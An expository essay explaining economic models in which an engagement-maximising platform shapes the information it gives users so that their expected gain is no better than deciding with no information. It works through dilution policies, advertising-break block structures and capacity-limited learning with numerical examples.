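# Why engagement-maximising information provision can leave users no better off than having no information at all

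## What exactly is the claim, and in what terms is it stated?

Most large online platforms are free to use and make their money from advertising. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) reports that advertising brought in 97% of Facebook's revenue and 81% of Google's in the first quarter of 2022. Because these platforms sell their users' attention, they have a reason to hold back some useful information: a user who finds what she came for may close the app and see no more advertisements. But a feed that never delivered anything useful would attract nobody. Since about 2020, a few economic theorists have worked out the platform's best way to handle this tradeoff and how much users would gain from it.

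Suppose a platform controls all the information a user can get about a decision, knows exactly what she wants, and arranges the flow of information to maximise her engagement, meaning the time she spends or the amount of information she takes in. The user understands this arrangement, reasons perfectly and can leave whenever she likes. Then her average payoff from using the platform, after subtracting the value of the time she spends there, equals what she would have got by deciding at once with no information. She does learn something and decides better because of it, but the time she gives up is worth exactly as much to her as the improvement in her decision.

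The claim is a theorem about a model, and it holds only under conditions that later sections examine. Understanding it requires a few ideas from probability and decision theory.

### States, beliefs and signals

Hébert and Zhong's *Engagement Maximization* (2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A user must choose between two actions, *l* and *r*. The world is in one of two states, L or R, which she considers equally likely. Her payoff is +1 if her action matches the state and −1 if it does not. Each unit of time she spends on the platform before acting reduces her payoff by 2. She might be choosing between two flats, one of which is damp, and reading reviews on a site to find out which.

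A *state of the world* is whatever the user would need to know to choose well. It takes one of finitely many values before she starts and does not change. Her *belief* is the probabilities she gives to the possible states. When there are two states, we can describe her belief with a single number, $q$, the probability she gives to R. Her belief at the start is the *prior*, here $q_0 = 0.5$.

The platform moves this belief by sending signals. A signal is informative if its probability depends on the state, as when a bad review is more likely for a damp flat than for a dry one. The platform's *information policy* is its rule for which signals to send, when, and with what probability. The user knows the policy but not which signals it will produce for her. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, reweighting each state by how likely the signal was in that state. If a review points to the true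 state 80% of the time, a user who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.8 when the review favours R and to 0.2 when it favours L.

Those two outcomes are equally likely, and their average is 0.5, which is where she began. This is no accident of the symmetric prior. If she starts at 0.6, the same review favours R with probability 0.56 and takes her to about 0.857; it favours L with probability 0.44 and takes her to about 0.273. Weight the two by their probabilities and the average is 0.6 again. A rational person cannot expect her belief to drift in a particular direction. If she knew today that tomorrow's reviews would on average push her towards R, she would already have grounds to believe in R more strongly today. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*:

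$$\mathbb{E}\left[q_{t+\delta}\mid \text{everything seen up to } t\right]=q_t .$$

The martingale property is the only restriction that the user's rationality places on what the platform can make her believe. Hébert and Zhong let the platform choose any path of beliefs that is a martingale and respects a cap on how much the user can absorb per unit of time. The platform therefore cannot move her beliefs toward R on average, but it can decide how far they spread out, and when.

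### What the user gains and what she pays

How much is a belief worth? If the user acts when her belief is $q$, she picks whichever action has the higher expected payoff. Choosing *r* gives $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ on average, and choosing *l* gives $1-2q$. The larger of the two is her *decision value*:

$$\hat u(q)=\max\{2q-1,\;1-2q\}=|2q-1| .$$

With more states and actions, the decision value is still the highest expected payoff of any action at the current belief. In the example, it is 0 at the prior, where she can only guess, and 1 when she knows the state for certain. Its graph against $q$ is a V with its lowest point at 0.5.

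The expected payoff of any single action is a straight line in $q$. The V follows the highest of these lines, so it is *convex*, meaning that a straight chord between two of its points never runs below it. By the martingale property, a signal spreads out the user's belief without changing its average. Spreading belief out along a convex curve can raise her average payoff but never lower it. Free information therefore never hurts, on average, someone who uses it rationally. Intuitively, this is because she could always ignore it.

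A review may also not help. A user at 0.6 who sees the 80% review expects a payoff of 0.6, against 0.2 if she acts straight away. If the review is instead right only 55% of the time, her belief moves to about 0.65 or about 0.55. She chooses *r* in both cases, so the review is worth nothing to her, even though it shifts her belief slightly.

In the example, the decision value measures how well she chooses. Hébert and Zhong point out that the same function can instead represent the pleasure of knowing something, and the mathematics stays the same as long as the function is convex.

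The *delay cost*, written $\kappa$, is subtracted from this gain and is 2 per unit of time in the example. Koh and Sanguanmoo defend this simple subtraction on the ground that attending to one thing means neglecting another. The user loses the other use of her time, and that loss does not depend on the stakes of the decision.

She decides when to leave. Her *stopping time*, $\tau$, is the moment at which she stops looking and acts, and it is usually random because it depends on what she happens to see. She may use any rule for stopping that relies only on what the platform has shown her so far. Being rational, she picks the rule that gives her the most on average, and the number that the whole theory turns on is her *surplus*:

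$$\text{surplus}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(q_\tau)\right]-\hat u(q_0)}_{\text{gain from deciding better}}\;-\;\underbrace{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tau\right]}_{\text{cost of the time}} .$$

The term $\hat u(q_0)$ is the *no-information payoff*, which the user gets by acting immediately on her prior. In the example it is 0. If the platform told her the true state after 0.1 units of time, she would gain 1, lose 0.2 by waiting, and keep a surplus of 0.8. If it told her after 0.3 units, her surplus would be 0.4.

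Her surplus cannot fall below zero, because one of the rules open to her is to leave immediately, which gives exactly zero. Economists call this floor her *participation constraint*. The claim is that a platform which maximises engagement reduces her surplus to zero. Hébert and Zhong say that maximising engagement minimises the user's welfare, subject only to her being willing to take part.

### Why a free exit does not protect her

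People often report spending hours on platforms and getting little from it. Two familiar explanations are weak self-control and deception. Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) offer a version of the first, in which users' preferences are inconsistent over time, and Hébert and Zhong contrast their own account with it. Neither explanation applies to the user in Hébert and Zhong's account, who has no habits or regrets, knows the platform's policy in full, and receives only signals that mean what the policy implies they mean. The platform also doesn't care which action she finally takes, whereas in most of the literature on persuasion the sender of information wants the receiver to do something in particular.

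The result looks less strange when compared with monopoly pricing. A monopolist who knows exactly what a buyer would pay can charge that price and keep the entire gain from the trade, so the buyer's freedom to walk away only protects her from a loss. *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2020) draws this parallel explicitly, with information as the product and attention as the price.

The parallel is imperfect, though, because a shopkeeper collects the price when he hands over the goods, while a platform can't collect a user's attention in advance. It has to take up her time gradually, and she can leave at any point with whatever she has learned. Once partial information gives her a fair idea of the answer, the rest is worth less to her and she is closer to leaving. It is therefore far from obvious that the platform can keep her for as much time as the full information is worth to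 her. In the simplest version, it does so by sending nothing informative until a single decisive signal arrives at a random moment.

### What "no better off" means

The phrase refers to an average over all possible outcomes, taken before the user starts, so gains on some visits cancel losses on others. In the two-state example, a user who learns the state after 0.1 units of time comes out 0.8 ahead. One who waits two units ends with $1-4=-3$ and would have done better never to open the site. She still made no mistake by continuing, because at each moment the time already spent could not be recovered and going on was at least as good as stopping.

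The phrase also does not mean that the platform harms her. Her average payoff is the same as it would be without the platform, and she acts with better information. Her loss in the model is the gain she could have had from that information, which went to the platform instead.

The claim compares the user's expected payoff with what she would get by acting at once on her prior, which need not be zero. A user who starts out 80% sure of R can expect 0.6 without any information, and an engagement-maximising platform would also leave her with 0.6. An early abstract of *Attention Capture* (2022) said that every optimal design leaves the user with "zero utility", which is easy to misread as a payoff of zero. The later version explains that the zero is the difference between her utility with the platform's information and her utility with none. (In the two-state example, the two readings coincide.)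 She can still be a good deal worse off than under the *user-optimal benchmark*, the information she would choose for herself if she controlled the feed.

### Where the result comes from

Three papers reached the result within about two years of one another, but they use different terms for the same two parties. Knoepfle calls the user the "receiver" and the platform the "sender", Koh and Sanguanmoo call them the "decision maker" and the "designer", and Hébert and Zhong call them the "agent" and the "principal".

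Knoepfle's paper is the oldest. The research centre run jointly by the universities of Bonn and Mannheim issued it as a discussion paper in October 2020. It mainly studies several senders competing for one receiver, and uses the single-sender case as a comparison. In that case, the receiver pays a fixed cost for each visit, and Knoepfle proves that the receiver's payoff in any equilibrium is the same as with no information. The revised version, *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024), presents this result as its first theorem rather than as a lemma. The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. Queen Mary University of London's *Publications* page for Knoepfle lists only a one-page entry in the proceedings of a 2024 computer science and economics conference.

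Hébert and Zhong first posted *Engagement Maximization* in July 2022. *Theoretical Economics* has accepted the version of 25 March 2026, and EconPapers lists the paper as forthcoming there. In their model, the user can absorb only a limited amount of information per unit of time, and the platform may care about what she learns as well as how long she stays.

Koh and Sanguanmoo followed with a paper in September 2022, last revised in December 2024. They drop the limit on absorption and ask more generally which patterns of stopping times information policies can produce. In doing so, they show that the zero-surplus result holds for any platform that always prefers the user to stay longer, however it values early minutes relative to late ones. Koh (2025), a curriculum vitae from that autumn, lists the paper as "revise and resubmit" at the *Journal of Political Economy*, meaning that the editors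 had asked for changes and had not yet accepted it.

Hébert and Zhong take the agreement between these models as a sign that the result is robust. That seems fair up to a point, since the models differ in how time runs, in what the platform values and in whether the user's capacity is limited, and the user gains nothing in all of them. But in the single-platform case they also share their strongest assumptions, that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can shape her information however it likes, so their agreement is no evidence about what happens when those assumptions fail.

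## How can a platform take the whole benefit from a user who is free to leave?

Assume for now that the user can absorb any amount of information instantly, and that the platform cares only about how long she stays. The first step in finding the platform's best policy is to work out the most time she would be willing to give up.

### The most time she will give

A user who learns the true state picks the best action for it. A user who acts now gets her decision value, $\hat u(q)$. *Attention Capture* uses the symbol $\phi(q)$ for the difference between the two, the value of full information at belief $q$. In the two-state example, knowing the state guarantees a payoff of 1, so

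$$\phi(q)=1-|2q-1| .$$

The full answer is worth more to a user who is less certain. It is worth 1 to a user with a belief of 0.5, 0.4 to a user with a belief of 0.8, and nothing to a user who is already certain.

No policy can improve her decision by more than $\phi(q_0)$ on average, because no information beats the whole truth. And since she can always leave at once, the time she spends cannot cost her more, on average, than the improvement is worth. Putting these together gives

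$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\hat u(q_\tau)]-\hat u(q_0)\;\le\;\phi(q_0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\tau]\le\frac{\phi(q_0)}{\kappa}.$$

Her expected time on the platform therefore cannot exceed the value of full information divided by the delay cost. This limit is 1/2 in the example and only 0.2 for a user who starts at 0.8.

Koh and Sanguanmoo work out a second case in their conference slides for *Attention Capture*. A user thinks one of two states has probability 1/3. She loses 1 if she chooses wrongly and 1/9 for each period she waits. If she acted at once, she would be wrong a third of the time, so learning the state for certain is worth 1/3 to her. At a loss of 1/9 per period, the ceiling on waiting is three periods.

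If a platform reaches the ceiling, both inequalities hold with equality. The user ends up choosing as well as if she knew the truth, but the loss from the time she spent exactly cancels the gain from choosing better, so the platform has taken the whole benefit.

The platform has to time its information carefully, because the user reconsiders at every moment whether to stay. Suppose it opens with a free review that points to the true state 80% of the time. Her belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2, so the rest of the answer is worth only 0.4 to her, and she will wait at most 0.2 units of time for it on average. The platform has lost three fifths of the time it could have held her, and she keeps a surplus of at least 0.6. If it instead promises the full answer after one unit of time, she never opens the site, because she would lose 2 by waiting and gain only 1 from the answer.

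### A constant chance of the answer

A dilution avoids both mistakes. In the example, the platform sends nothing informative until a random moment, when it sends the full answer. The answer arrives at a rate of 2 per unit of time, so while she waits, it has about a 2% chance of arriving in the next 0.01 units. This chance is the same whether the state is L or R, so she learns nothing about the state from not having received the answer, and her belief stays at 0.5 until it arrives.

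At any moment, staying another 0.01 units of time lowers her payoff by 0.02 through delay and gives her a 2% chance of an answer worth 1, an expected gain of 0.02. She is therefore indifferent between staying and leaving, and the models assume that an indifferent user stays. This assumption matters little, because the platform can make her strictly prefer to stay by raising the rate at which answers arrive slightly above 2 per unit of time. At a rate of 2.1, for example, her average wait would fall from 0.5 to about 0.476, and her surplus would be about 0.05. The platform can make this surplus as small as it likes by choosing a rate closer to 2.

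With a constant rate of 2, the average wait is 1/2, the ceiling. For any other decision, the platform sets the rate at $\kappa/\phi(q_0)$. In the second case above, where time comes in whole periods, the platform delivers the answer with probability 1/3 each period. The expected gain per period is $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$, which equals the cost.

But why does she not give up after a long and fruitless wait? The chance that no answer has come by time $t$ is $e^{-2t}$, and this formula has a special property:

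$$P(\tau>s+t\mid\tau>s)=\frac{e^{-2(s+t)}}{e^{-2s}}=e^{-2t}=P(\tau>t).$$

However long a user has waited, her remaining wait has the same distribution as it had at the start. Mathematicians call this property *memorylessness*. After three units of time on the site, she has the same belief as a newcomer and the same chance of an answer in the next minute, and she gives up as much by waiting that minute. She can't recover the three units by leaving. So if staying was acceptable when she arrived, it still is, and she stays until the answer comes.

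She can behave like this without making any mistake in her reasoning. She would be wrong to conclude from the long silence either that the answer must be due soon or that it will never come.

In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong attribute the term "dilution" to Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), who used it for a single experiment that produces its result with some probability and otherwise produces nothing. Hébert and Zhong repeat such an experiment continuously until it produces a result.

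### Who ends up ahead

Every user in the example eventually learns the state and earns 1 from her decision, so her net payoff is $1-2\tau$. The average payoff is zero, but almost every user ends up with either a gain (if $\tau<1/2$) or a loss (if $\tau>1/2$).

About 63% of users receive the answer within half a unit of time and finish above zero, the payoff they could have expected from guessing. They gain 0.58 on average, while the other 37% lose 1 on average, so the average payoff across all users is zero. The median user waits about 0.35 units and gains 0.31. A user who gets her answer immediately gains close to 1, the best possible result, but losses have no limit. Between 13% and 14% of users wait longer than one unit and end below −1, which is worse than if they had guessed wrong at once.

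So even if a platform leaves its users with no surplus, a clear majority of them could say, when surveyed after a visit, that it had been worth their time.

The spread comes from this particular policy. If the platform could promise the answer at exactly time 1/2, and users believed it, every user would end with zero surplus. The average wait and surplus would be the same as under the dilution.

### Why no optimal policy leaves her a surplus

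A platform that earns the same from each minute is indifferent between those two policies. Most platforms probably don't value every minute equally, since an advertisement in the first minute may be worth more or less than one in the fortieth. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the platform's earnings from a visit be any function $f(\tau)$ that always rises with the length of the visit. They prove that every optimal policy for such a platform leaves the user with zero surplus (Proposition 1).

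Suppose instead that the platform delivers the full answer after 0.3 units, leaving the user a surplus of 0.4. It could add 0.2 units of silence before the same policy. Waiting through the silence lowers her payoff by 0.4, exactly the surplus she stood to gain, so she is still willing to start. The remaining silence only gets shorter as she waits, so she has no reason to leave partway through. When it ends, her belief is the same as when she arrived and the time already spent no longer affects her choice, so she responds to the old policy as before. Every visit is now 0.2 units longer. A platform that always prefers longer visits therefore earns more, so the old policy was not optimal.

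The platform can do the same with any policy that leaves the user a surplus $s>0$, by adding a silence of length $s/\kappa$. The silence works like an entry fee, except that the user gives up time instead of money. If time comes in whole periods and the surplus is worth less than one of them, the platform adds a silent period only with some probability.

The argument depends on the platform knowing the size of the user's surplus. If the burden of waiting through the silence outweighs what she stands to gain, she leaves before seeing anything useful. The argument does not depend on the shape of $f$, the number of states or what the platform does after the silence.

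A policy that leaves the user with zero surplus isn't necessarily optimal for the platform. If a platform shows her the 80% review after 0.3 units of time, and nothing else, she gets an improvement worth 0.6 but loses 0.6 by waiting, so her surplus is zero. The platform gets only 0.3 units of her time, when it could get 0.5 by replacing the review with the full answer and lengthening the wait.

### Why the platform can restrict itself to all or nothing

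This replacement is half of a more general result. The platform could choose among an enormous number of policies, with hints of different strengths, contradictory reviews, and long runs of misleading evidence. *Attention Capture* simplifies the problem with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call a *reduction principle*. For any policy, there is a simple one that produces exactly the same distribution of leaving times. Under the simple policy, at each moment the user either learns the whole truth and leaves, or stays with a belief that she could have predicted from the start.

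The proof changes the original policy in two ways.

Whenever a user would have left with partial information, the platform now tells her the truth at that moment. She still leaves then, because she has nothing more to learn. The prospect of a better answer makes users more willing to wait, so nobody leaves earlier than before.

The platform also stops sending any signal that would separate the users who keep waiting. Suppose that under the old policy half of them had moved to a belief of 0.6 and half to 0.4, where each could have left and expected 0.2. If the platform withholds the signals that moved them, they all stay at 0.5, where leaving is worth nothing. Waiting is at least as good on average as it was before, and leaving is worse, so users who were willing to wait still are. This works for any decision because the decision value is convex, so averaging beliefs cannot raise what a user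 expects from leaving.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that when users start with an opinion, the platform can always choose a policy under which those still waiting become less certain over time, or at least no more certain. This moves them towards the beliefs at which the full answer is worth most, known in the paper as the *basin of uncertainty*. In the example, the basin is the single belief 0.5.

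If users start out 80% sure of R, a plain dilution would give them the answer at rate 5, for an average wait of 0.2. Alternatively, the platform could begin by confirming R at once to three quarters of the users for whom R is true. These users, 60% of the total, leave immediately. The rest are evenly split between states R and L, so when they receive no confirmation, their belief in R falls from 0.8 to 0.5. This raises the value of the answer to them from 0.4 to 1, and they will now wait half a unit on average. They make up 40% of all users, so the average wait across all users is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is again the ceiling.

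Users who got an immediate answer finish with a payoff of 1, while the rest average 0 once the loss from waiting is subtracted. The average across all users is 0.6, which is what each could have expected without the platform. The immediate answer improved nobody's choice, since it only confirmed *r* to users who would have chosen it anyway, but not receiving it made the others doubt *r* enough to stay.

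Real feeds are full of partial clues, which is consistent with the reduction principle. The principle implies only that a platform that cares solely about how long users stay loses nothing by leaving these clues out. A policy with partial clues can sometimes produce the same leaving times.

### Advertising breaks

Between a single fixed date and a constant chance lie many policies with the same average wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a family they call *block structures*. Time divides into blocks. During a block the user learns nothing. When it ends she has some chance of getting the full answer, and if she does not get it, she is exactly indifferent between leaving and sitting through the next block. (The last stretch can be an exception.)

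In the two-state example, blocks of equal length work out as follows.

| Length of a block | Cost of sitting through it | Chance of the answer at its end | Average number of blocks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% | 50 | 0.5 |

The chance of getting the information at the end of each block has to make waiting through that block worthwhile. With a single block of length 0.5, the policy is the fixed-date policy. As the length of the blocks shrinks towards zero, it approaches the dilution policy with rate 2.

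Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret each block as an advertisement that the user cannot skip, like those on YouTube, Spotify and TikTok. Afterwards she may get what she came for, or she may get another advertisement. By then she cannot get back the time she spent on the first one, so she is willing to go on, even if she wishes she had never started. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because on YouTube the video does start after an advertisement, and the viewer is uncertain whether it contains anything she wanted.

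If the user starts in the basin of uncertainty, or if there are only two states and two actions, some block structure is always among the platform's best options, whatever $f$ looks like. This is because block structures are the *extreme points* of the feasible distributions of leaving times with a given average, meaning those that are not mixtures of other feasible distributions with that average. The platform's expected earnings from a mixture are the average of its earnings from the parts, so it can never earn more from the mixture than from the best part.

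The user must be willing to stay at every point, not only at the beginning, and this rules out some policies that she would accept in advance. Suppose the platform gives half its users the answer immediately and promises it to the other half at time 1. The average wait is 0.5 and the average surplus is zero, so a user would agree to this in advance. But once she finds that she is in the second half, waiting would lower her payoff by 2 and the answer would raise it by only 1, so she leaves. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this kind of policy in their slides for *Attention Capture* to show why the platform cannot spread out waiting times as far as it might like.

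### How the platform's earnings shape the wait

Which of these policies the platform prefers depends on how its earnings grow with the length of a visit.

If each extra minute earns less than the one before, $f$ is *concave*. This might be the case if users soon tire of advertisements. The platform then dislikes variation in the length of visits, because what it gains from a longer visit is less than what it loses from an equally shortened one. Jensen's inequality makes this exact:

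$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tau)]\le f(\mathbb{E}[\tau])\le f\!\left(\frac{\phi(q_0)}{\kappa}\right).$$

The platform reaches the right-hand side by revealing nothing until time $\phi(q_0)/\kappa$ and then revealing everything. In the example, every user waits half a unit of time. Whether users would believe a promise to reveal everything at that time is a separate question.

If each extra minute earns the platform more than the one before, $f$ is *convex*, and the platform wants a few very long visits even if many others are short. It spreads the waiting times as widely as the user's freedom to leave allows by keeping her indifferent between staying and leaving at every moment. For a user in the basin, it does this through the dilution. If a user starts with an opinion, the platform first moves her towards the basin, as in the example of the user at 0.8, because users who remain there will accept longer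 waits.

Marketing researchers often describe responses to advertising as S-shaped. People hardly notice the first few advertisements, then respond strongly, and finally tire of them. Koh and Sanguanmoo show in their Proposition 2 that, with responses of this shape, the best policy for a user in the basin has the answer arrive at a constant rate until some date $t^*$. A user who has still not received it gets silence for as long as she will tolerate, which is half a unit in the example, and then the answer for certain. The platform picks $t^*$ so that the silence covers the minutes that earn most. If the silence began earlier, her patience would run out while an extra minute was still valuable to the platform.

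The same proposition covers a platform that earns nothing until a visit passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold in the two-state example is one unit of time. No user would wait that long for a certain answer, because the wait would cost her 2. So the platform sends the answer at rate 2 for the first half unit, which is just enough to keep her there. About 37% of users reach the end of that period without an answer. They are willing to wait another half unit for a certain one, which takes them to the threshold. The platform earns nothing from the other 63%, but no user would have started waiting without the chance of an early answer.

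All these cases depend on the shape of the platform's earnings relative to the user's dislike of spending time. A platform that earns the same from every minute behaves like a convex one if the user minds each extra minute less than the last. *Getting the Agent to Wait*, a 2024 paper by Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, models users of this kind. Waiting doesn't take a fixed amount from them per minute. Instead, they discount the future, so a later answer is worth proportionally less to them. If an answer loses half its value with every unit of waiting, one that comes after exactly one unit is worth half its full value. One that comes either immediately or after two units, with equal chances, is worth 62.5% on average, although the average wait is the same. A platform that doesn't discount can use this difference to keep users longer. It releases some information early, which persuades them to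 wait for later periods, when they are easier to keep. A platform more impatient than its users does better with a single fixed release date.

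## What changes when the user can absorb only so much information at a time?

In the last section, the user could take in the whole answer the instant it arrived, but real readers can't. Someone choosing between two flats may have two hundred reviews in front of her and still be unsure after an hour. Hébert and Zhong include this limit in their model in *Engagement Maximization*. The platform's payoff in their model also depends on the information the user absorbs, not on her time as such. The user still ends up with no surplus, but the earlier proof, in which the platform adds a stretch of silence, no longer works.

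### Measuring what she absorbs

A limit on information needs a unit. Hébert and Zhong measure information with a function of the user's belief, $H$, which can be any smooth and strongly convex function. In their examples, it is the negative of *entropy*, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for communications engineering. With two states, the entropy of a belief $q$ is

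$$h(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q),\qquad H(q)=-h(q).$$

Entropy is highest at a belief of 0.5, where it equals $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, and falls to zero when the user is certain. The information in a signal is the average amount by which it lowers her entropy, measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. For a user who starts at 0.5, the full answer contains 0.693 nats, a review that is right 80% of the time contains 0.193, and one that is right 55% of the time contains 0.005.

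The *capacity limit*, $\chi$, is the most information she can absorb per unit of time. Whatever she has seen so far, over the next stretch of length $\delta$ the policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(q_{t+\delta})-H(q_t)\mid \text{everything seen up to } t\right]\le \chi\,\delta .$$

In Hébert and Zhong's two-state example, the user's capacity is $\chi=1$, so she needs at least 0.693 units of time on average to absorb the full answer. The answer is worth 1 to her, but at a delay cost of 2 per unit of time, she would lose at least 1.39 by waiting for it. The dilution from the last section delivers the full answer at a rate of 2, which would require a capacity of 1.39. With a capacity of 1, she can absorb it at a rate of at most about 1.44, and at that rate she would rather leave and guess.

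The limit applies to an average, so the user can still absorb a large piece of news in an instant, as long as such news is rare. One way to make sense of this is to imagine a feed in which most items are irrelevant to her decision. She has to look at each item to find out whether it matters, and this takes up her capacity even when the item is useless.

The idea of a processing limit comes from *rational inattention*, a branch of economics that Christopher Sims founded. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes Sims's hypothesis that people know only part of what bears on a decision, but that the part they know is whatever would be most valuable to them, among all signals that contain no more information in Shannon's sense. Hébert and Zhong keep this limit on the person's own capacity to process information but let the platform choose the signals.

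### What she would choose for herself

Suppose for a moment that the user controls the feed. How much time does she need to reach a given level of confidence?

Measured in this way, the total information is the same however she reaches the answer. If she first reads the 80% review and then learns the rest, she absorbs 0.193 nats and then 0.500, again 0.693 in total. The average time she needs is therefore at least the total information divided by her capacity. *Time preference and information acquisition* (Zhong, 2018) proves this bound and shows that she takes longer only if she leaves some capacity idle or absorbs something she does not use.

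Zhong compares three ways of learning the full answer, each of which takes one unit of time on average. The user can accumulate evidence steadily and finish at exactly time 1. She can follow a noisy signal that gradually pushes her belief up or down until she is certain. Or she can wait for a decisive signal that arrives at a constant rate of 1. Only the spread of finishing times differs. A user who discounts the future would prefer the decisive signal because its spread is widest. A user with a constant delay cost would have no preference among the three.

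Information therefore has a price. Each nat takes at least $1/\chi$ units of time, and each unit of time lowers her payoff by $\kappa$, so a nat costs her at least $\kappa/\chi$. In the example, this is 2. Her best choice is to buy information at this price for as long as it improves her decision by more than it costs:

$$V^B(q_0)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\hat u(q)-\frac{\kappa}{\chi}\bigl(H(q)-H(q_0)\bigr)\right].$$

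Here $\pi$ is the probability distribution of her belief at the moment she leaves, and it can be any distribution whose average is the prior. The solution is the user-optimal benchmark. Time does not appear in the formula, even though she is choosing how to learn over time. This simplification relies on *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time* (Hébert and Woodford, 2023), which shows that a person gathering evidence over time makes each choice with the same probability as one who acquires all her information at once.

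In the example, she only has to choose how accurate her answer should be. If it is right with probability $p$, her decision improves by $2p-1$, and she pays $2(\ln 2-h(p))$ for the information. Each small increase in $p$ adds to the benefit at a constant rate of 2, but adds to the cost at a rate of $2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as she approaches certainty. The two rates are equal when $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1$, so

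$$p=\frac{e}{1+e}\approx 0.731 .$$

She therefore wants a quick, rough answer. It contains 0.111 nats, so it takes her 0.111 units of time on average. She gains 0.462 from a better decision, loses 0.222 by waiting, and keeps a surplus of 0.24.

By the same calculation, she stops wanting information once her belief reaches 0.731 or 0.269, because learning more is no longer worth the time it takes. In the last section, a user who was 80% sure of R would wait up to 0.2 units of time for the full answer, because she could absorb it at once. With a capacity of 1, she leaves immediately, whatever the platform offers.

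### Why silence no longer pays

The platform's revenue depends on its *engagement measure*, $G$, which is another convex function of the user's belief. If she arrives with belief $q_0$ and leaves with belief $q_\tau$, the platform earns $G(q_\tau)-G(q_0)$. It chooses its information policy to maximise this amount on average. In the simplest case, $G=H$, every nat she absorbs earns the platform the same amount. Hébert and Zhong have in mind a feed that shows advertisements in proportion to the content she takes in.

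In the last section, a platform could take the surplus it left its users by starting with a period of silence. In the present model, silence can remove the surplus without benefiting the platform. Suppose the platform offers the user's favourite policy, which leaves her a surplus of 0.24. If it added 0.12 units of silence at the start, she would still be willing to stay, but her surplus would fall to zero. She learns nothing during the silence, so she would still absorb only 0.111 nats, and the platform would earn no more than before.

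So under the earlier argument, the platform has no reason to take her surplus. Hébert and Zhong similarly note, in an earlier version of *Engagement Maximization*, that the user cannot simply hand her payoff to the platform. If she could pay in money, the platform would gain whatever she gave up. Here the platform benefits only if she learns more, and it may not always be able to turn the last of her surplus into extra learning.

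### From two inequalities to one constraint

Lemma 1 of *Engagement Maximization* gives two facts about any policy under which the user stops when it is best for her. Hébert and Zhong start from these facts to work out what the platform can achieve.

As in the last section, the improvement in her decision must be worth at least the time she spends:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(q_\tau)\right]-\hat u(q_0)\;\ge\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

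She also cannot absorb information faster than her capacity allows, so the total she absorbs is at most her capacity multiplied by the time she spends:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(q_\tau)\right]-H(q_0)\;\le\;\chi\,\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

The first inequality sets a maximum for the average visit and the second sets a minimum. A policy is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat u(q_\tau)-\hat u(q_0)\right]}_{\text{gain from deciding better}}\;\ge\;\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\ge\;\underbrace{\frac{\kappa}{\chi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(q_\tau)-H(q_0)\right]}_{\text{least possible cost of the information}} .$$

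The two ends of this chain depend only on the beliefs with which users leave. Hébert and Zhong therefore set time aside and let the platform choose the distribution $\pi$ directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G(q)-G(q_0)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\kappa}{\chi}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[H(q)-H(q_0)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat u(q)-\hat u(q_0)\right].$$

They call this the *relaxed problem* because it drops some of the restrictions the platform faces. The constraint requires only that, when the user arrives, the information be worth what she gives up for it, and does not ensure that she will want to stay at every later moment. The solution is therefore an upper limit on what the platform can earn, which it may not be able to reach.

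### Why the constraint binds

Any optimal solution uses up the whole of the user's gain, so the two sides of the constraint are equal. To prove this, Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform can profit from some information and that its ideal policy, the one it would choose if she could not leave, would cost her more than it is worth. In the example, the ideal policy is to teach her the full answer, which would leave her with a surplus of −0.386. (With a capacity above 1.39, she would accept the full answer, and the platform would have nothing left to teach her.)

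Any distribution that leaves slack in the constraint cannot be optimal, because the platform could do better by replacing its usual signal with its ideal one in a small fraction of cases. The user would lose a little surplus on average, but the constraint would still hold if the fraction were small enough. The platform would earn more, because its ideal policy earns more than any policy the user would accept.

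The platform could modify the user's favourite policy so that, when the signal arrives, she gets the full answer 38% of the time and the usual 73.1% answer otherwise. Her surplus would be 0.62 × 0.24 − 0.38 × 0.386, which is zero. She would absorb 0.334 nats on average, three times as much as under her favourite policy. The extra information reduces her surplus and increases the platform's earnings, as silence did in the last section.

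This argument holds even when $G$ differs from $H$, so it also covers platforms that earn more from some kinds of learning than from others. However, it assumes that the platform's earnings are an average over the beliefs users hold when they leave. In this respect the model is narrower than Koh and Sanguanmoo's, where the value of a visit to the platform can be any increasing function of its length.

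### Finding the platform's best policy

The mixture in the last example leaves the user with no surplus, but it isn't the best the platform can do. To find the best distribution, Hébert and Zhong use a Lagrangian, a standard method for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. They prove in Proposition 1 that there is a number $\lambda\ge 0$ such that every solution to the relaxed problem also maximises

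$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\hat u(q)-\frac{\kappa}{\chi}H(q)+\lambda\,G(q)\right].$$

The first two terms are, apart from a constant, what the user maximises when she chooses for herself. The third is the platform's interest, which $\lambda$ converts into units of her payoff. If $\lambda$ were zero, the platform would choose what she wants.

When $G=H$, the last two terms combine into $-(\kappa/\chi-\lambda)H(q)$. This is the user's own problem with a smaller penalty on information. The platform therefore gives her the information she would choose if she valued her time less.

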